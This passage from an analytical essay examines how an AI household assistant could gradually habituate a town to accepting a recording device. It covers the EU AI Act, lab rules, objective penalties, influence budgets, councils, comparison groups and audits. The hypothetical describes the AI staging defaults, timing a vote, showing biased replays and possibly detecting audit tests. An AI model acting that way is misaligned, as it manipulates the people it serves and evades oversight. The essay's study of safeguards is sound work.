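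History B most likely does not meet the fourth condition. The main harms the guidelines list are physical, psychological, financial and economic. A family that has become less frank at dinner, and doesn't mind, has not obviously suffered any of them. According to the guidelines, psychological harm can build up unnoticed, and regulators should consider cumulative effects, the number of people affected and whether the harm is reversible. But the effect on individuals must still be significant, and regulators should read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The guidelines would permit a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since the benefit to health outweighs the temporary discomfort. Slow familiarization without clear harm would therefore probably be legal under Article 5(1)(a), even if everyone agreed that it was manipulation.

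EU consumer law requires regulators to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's choice, not that it causes significant harm. It can treat even accurate information as misleading if the presentation distorts a consumer's decision. This might stop a company from using the schedule to sell subscriptions to whole-day recording, but it wouldn't protect the vote, because voting isn't a commercial transaction.

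The manipulation ban has applied since February 2025, but regulators have had little time to enforce it. The European Commission's 2026 review of the prohibitions notes that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026, and that member states were still designating the responsible authorities. Enforcement began on that date, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Companies can now be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September, Denmark's digital agency announced that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

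Lawmakers also amended the Act in July 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists manipulation among the banned practices and now includes a ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December and shows that legislators can extend Article 5 within a couple of years, at least when the harm is easy to recognise. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so courts could read the manipulation ban more broadly or more narrowly than the Commission does.

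### Protecting preferences as well as behaviour

In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised an earlier draft of the Act for protecting only people's behaviour. They pointed out that an AI could distort someone's preferences without harmfully changing their behaviour until much later, and that the draft would not cover what the AI did in the meantime. They proposed that the Act also ban systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences. They define preferences as any mental processes that lead someone to like or dislike something, including unconscious ones, so the father's fading irritation at the light would probably count.

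Article 5(1)(a) still refers to behaviour. The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap somewhat by mentioning how people form opinions and values. They also say that the timing of the harm doesn't matter as long as the harm is reasonably likely.

How much the proposal would add depends on whether the ban on distorting preferences would still require significant harm, which Franklin and colleagues don't specify. If it did, history B would probably remain legal. If it didn't, a court would have to decide what counts as distorting a preference. It would need some idea of what the daughter would have wanted otherwise, and it would have to explain why a school that teaches children to love poetry isn't distorting their preferences too.

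### The laboratories' own rules

AI companies can forbid their models to do things that the law allows. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and never by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or biases. It treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing the influence or expects people to be upset if they learned of it. An assistant that followed this rule would have to be willing to tell families if it started with birthdays because few people object to them.

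This rule can therefore cover pace and defaults, although the legitimate means it lists are mostly things a model says or shows. The constitution's standard for relying on Claude gives less protection because it allows forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and people who are used to relying on an assistant may well endorse doing so.

OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec forbids the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis can count as steering, so this rule comes closer to covering the selection of replays and options. The Spec also requires a model that acts for a user to stay within an agreed scope. That should prevent an assistant from switching on the log of promises without permission, but the assistant could still ask when the family was most likely to agree. The rule against steering may not apply if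 the company running the assistant wants every home to record, because the agenda then isn't the model's own. However, OpenAI separately pledges not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework doesn't instruct a model how to behave, but sets a capability threshold that calls for further safety measures when reached. A model reaches it if, over the course of its interactions with people, it could systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. The definition could cover slow influence, but evaluators who test only conversations will miss what a model could do through defaults. As with the European ban, a gradual change that leaves people content might not count as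 severe harm.

Rules for a model's conduct also constrain the people who build products with it only to a limited extent. The model could follow every rule while engineers compared two versions of the device and found that families kept more recordings when it recorded birthdays by default.

### Taking away the reward for influence

A model's objective may reward manipulation even if its rules forbid it. In 2022, two groups of researchers proposed changing the objective so that an AI would gain less from changing people.

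In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of past users to predict how people's preferences would shift under an unreleased recommender. They also predict shifts they consider safe, such as how preferences would develop without the system's interference. During training, the recommender is penalised for any gap between the two predictions. In simulations, penalised recommenders avoided making users more predictable and still attracted engagement.

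The household ratings used earlier show how such a penalty works. The staged plan is 20 points behind doing nothing after four months, then gains 10 points a month on it. If the AI loses 10 points a month from the fifth month for having changed the family's preferences, the plan never catches up. If the AI loses only 5, the plan still pulls ahead from the ninth month, so a penalty that is too small delays habituation without preventing it.

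In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) draw a diagram of how an AI's actions lead to its reward. They mark some parts of the world as "delicate", meaning that the AI shouldn't use them as a means to an end. They then train the AI only on effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate parts.

In the household, recording can raise approval by settling quarrels or by changing what the family wants. If the family's wants are delicate, the designer calculates the AI's score as if those wants had developed as they would have without the AI, so the AI gets credit only for settling quarrels.

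But the AI also has no reason to avoid changing them. An assistant that records whole days because this really settles quarrels may get the family used to recording as a side effect. The objective doesn't count that effect, whereas a shift penalty would discourage it. The designer also has to decide whether to treat the mother's beliefs as delicate. If so, the AI gets no credit for teaching her anything true, but otherwise it can earn credit by persuading her that recordings settle quarrels, even with a biased selection of replays.

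Later results were less promising for both ideas. In the 2024 comparison of eight objectives, the ones that closely resembled these ideas either still allowed unwanted influence or often left the AI with little to do.

### A budget for changing people

The *bounded influence* proposal from Kanwal and Tran accepts that AI will change people and tries to limit how much. It compares the AI's policy, π, with a baseline policy, π₀. At each time *t*, the gap is

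Δ(t) = d(expected preferences under π, expected preferences under π₀),

where *d* is some measure of distance. The AI has to satisfy two conditions:

- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, so the gaps added up over time stay within a budget *B*.
- Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time *t*, so no single gap exceeds a cap δ.

Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline, not the change from one step to the next. An AI could therefore use the whole allowance in a single step, and one that moved people very slowly would still have to stop at the cap. The limit could also miss some changes because it applies to expected preferences. A policy equally likely to make the daughter love or hate recording might leave her expected preference unchanged, although it would certainly change her.

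The ten steps considered earlier each move average opinion by 0.16 standard deviations, and none of these shifts fades. Together they raise approval from 15% to 71%. If the baseline is that nobody introduces the device and opinion stays put, the gap between opinion and the baseline is 0.16 after the first step, 0.32 after the second and 1.60 after the tenth, and the ten gaps add up to 8.8. With a cap of 0.8 on the gap and a budget of 4 for the sum of the gaps, the AI has to stop after the fifth step, when approval is 41%. It can hold opinion there for two more periods, which uses up the budget, and then has to let opinion return to the baseline.

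The sum counts a lasting gap again in every period, so an AI can sway a vote more by waiting until just before it. An AI that kept opinion 0.4 above the baseline for all ten periods would use the whole budget and end with 26% approval. One that did nothing for five periods and then kept opinion 0.8 above the baseline would use the same amount and end with 41%. Neither plan wins a majority here, but if 30% had approved at the start, the second would have produced a 61% majority within the limits. A budget that prevents large changes in opinion may therefore still allow an AI to decide a close vote.

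### Choosing the baseline

The result depends even more on the baseline. The table applies the same cap and budget to the same ten steps, and assumes that opinion moves evenly under each baseline.

| Baseline | Approval under the baseline at the end | Largest gap | Sum of gaps | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody introduces the device | 15% | 1.60 | 8.8 | No |
| The device spreads slowly from other towns, moving opinion by 0.10 a step | 49% | 0.60 | 3.3 | Yes |
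| The town runs a trial that moves opinion as fast as history B does | 71% | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The AI's conduct is the same in each row. A company that wanted its schedule approved would only have to argue that people were going to accept shared memory anyway.

The last row also shows that the measure can't distinguish histories A and B if opinion moves at the same pace in both, because it compares only what people want at each moment, not how they came to want it. If that trial were the baseline, an assistant that never mentioned the device would be the one to break the limits, because families would end up 1.60 away from where the trial would have taken them.

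Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, budget, cap and measure of distance open. For the baseline, they suggest minimal intervention for some purposes and a human tutor in education. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect harm, such as addiction or discrimination. These are reasonable choices, but somebody has to decide which changes are normal before using the formula to identify excessive ones. A town could at least make that decision before the AI starts and keep the company from changing it later.

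Two of their other constraints deal with matters that a budget doesn't cover. *Epistemic integrity* requires that the AI not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. This would count against the biased replays that misled the mother, and against defaults that wrongly convince the daughter there is no way out, since every household can switch the device off. It wouldn't help the father, who has no false belief about the light and has simply stopped noticing it.

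*Empowerment under uncertainty* requires an AI to keep people's options open to the extent that it is unsure what they want. Few people have a settled view of shared memory at first, so the assistant would have to keep the calendar and the front door working for families that refused to record. But this requirement weakens as the AI becomes more confident about people's preferences, and habituation could make those preferences stable and easy to predict.

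### Separating the proposer from the organiser

Institutions can limit an AI without measuring anyone's preferences. The simplest way is to keep the party that proposes an option from also controlling how people encounter it. For example, the AI could propose shared memory, while the town council would choose the default settings and set the date of the vote before the first device arrived.

In history B, this would stop the AI from switching on each step and from calling the vote when predicted approval peaked. The AI could still influence the result by choosing the replays, unless families or someone independent controlled those too. The council might also ask the AI which defaults to choose and accept whatever it recommended. To decide separately from the AI, the council would need advice from someone with no stake in the answer.

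The drawback is that the party that understands an option best may also know best how to introduce it. A physiotherapist proposes exercises and also decides their order and pace, and patients would gain little from having a committee set the schedule. A fixed voting date can also block a good change. If the benefits of shared memory took three years to appear and the vote came after one, people might reject something they would have had good reasons to accept. The council could allow a postponement, as long as neither the AI nor its maker could trigger it.

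### End dates

The council could make the switch-off test described earlier a standing rule. Every recording feature would stop after six months unless the household renewed it on a simple form showing the feature's original and current settings side by side.

An end date would prevent much of the acceptance that depends on nobody getting round to refusing. The father would have to think about the light again, at least briefly, when he filled in the renewal form. A family that had moved from birthdays to whole days would see how much had changed. An end date is less effective when people's wants have changed, because the daughter might renew without hesitation. Frequent renewals could also become a habit, as people learn to press "yes" without reading.

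Some legitimate changes need more permanence than this. Families may not bother to learn a new system that might disappear in six months, and a trial may end before people get over the initial awkwardness. The forgetful grandmother benefits most from the device and is also the most likely to forget to renew it. A rule could let her choose a longer period in advance, preferably with help from someone she trusts.

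### Unexposed comparison groups

Without a comparison group, a slow rise in approval looks like ordinary social change. The town could choose some households at random to receive the device later, and survey both groups at the same times. If approval rose equally in both, news or fashion would be a better explanation than the AI's schedule.

Suppose each group has 500 people and approval in the unexposed group stays at 15%. After the first of the ten steps, approval in the exposed group is 19%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be chance. After the second step the gap is 9 points, more than three times the standard error, and the town would have good evidence of an effect with eight steps left. The same evidence would help a regulator trying to prove that the AI had changed people's decisions.

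A comparison group can't show whether the effect came from learning or habituation, and History A would probably produce a gap as well. A gap gives the town reason to investigate, but a council that halted every programme with a measurable effect would block successful education along with manipulation. Waiting also delays the benefits if the device turns out to help people. In shared memory, the unexposed families would meet recorded neighbours at parties, so the comparison group might have to live in another town, and after several years it may be hard to find one where nobody has the device.

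### Outside audits

Of these safeguards, only an audit directly examines *why* the steps came in a particular order. Besides a list of the settings each family received, auditors would need the plans the AI rejected, its forecasts for each, the rule for choosing the date of the vote, and the replays it could have offered but didn't. In history B, these records would show that the AI chose the schedule for its predicted approval and that the mother had seen only the recordings that went well.

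If the AI learned the schedule through training, there may be no written plan for auditors to find. They could instead run copies of the assistant in simulated households and change one thing at a time. For example, they could tell one copy that the council had cancelled the vote and see whether it still introduced birthdays first. The result would be suggestive at best, because a capable model might detect the test.

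Audits also have drawbacks. An auditor who listens to family recordings invades the privacy that opponents of the device wanted to protect, so families should be able to refuse. Small organisations may drop useful programmes if they can't afford an audit. An auditor who treats every carefully ordered sequence as suspicious would object to good teaching, so auditors have to establish what each sequence was meant to achieve.
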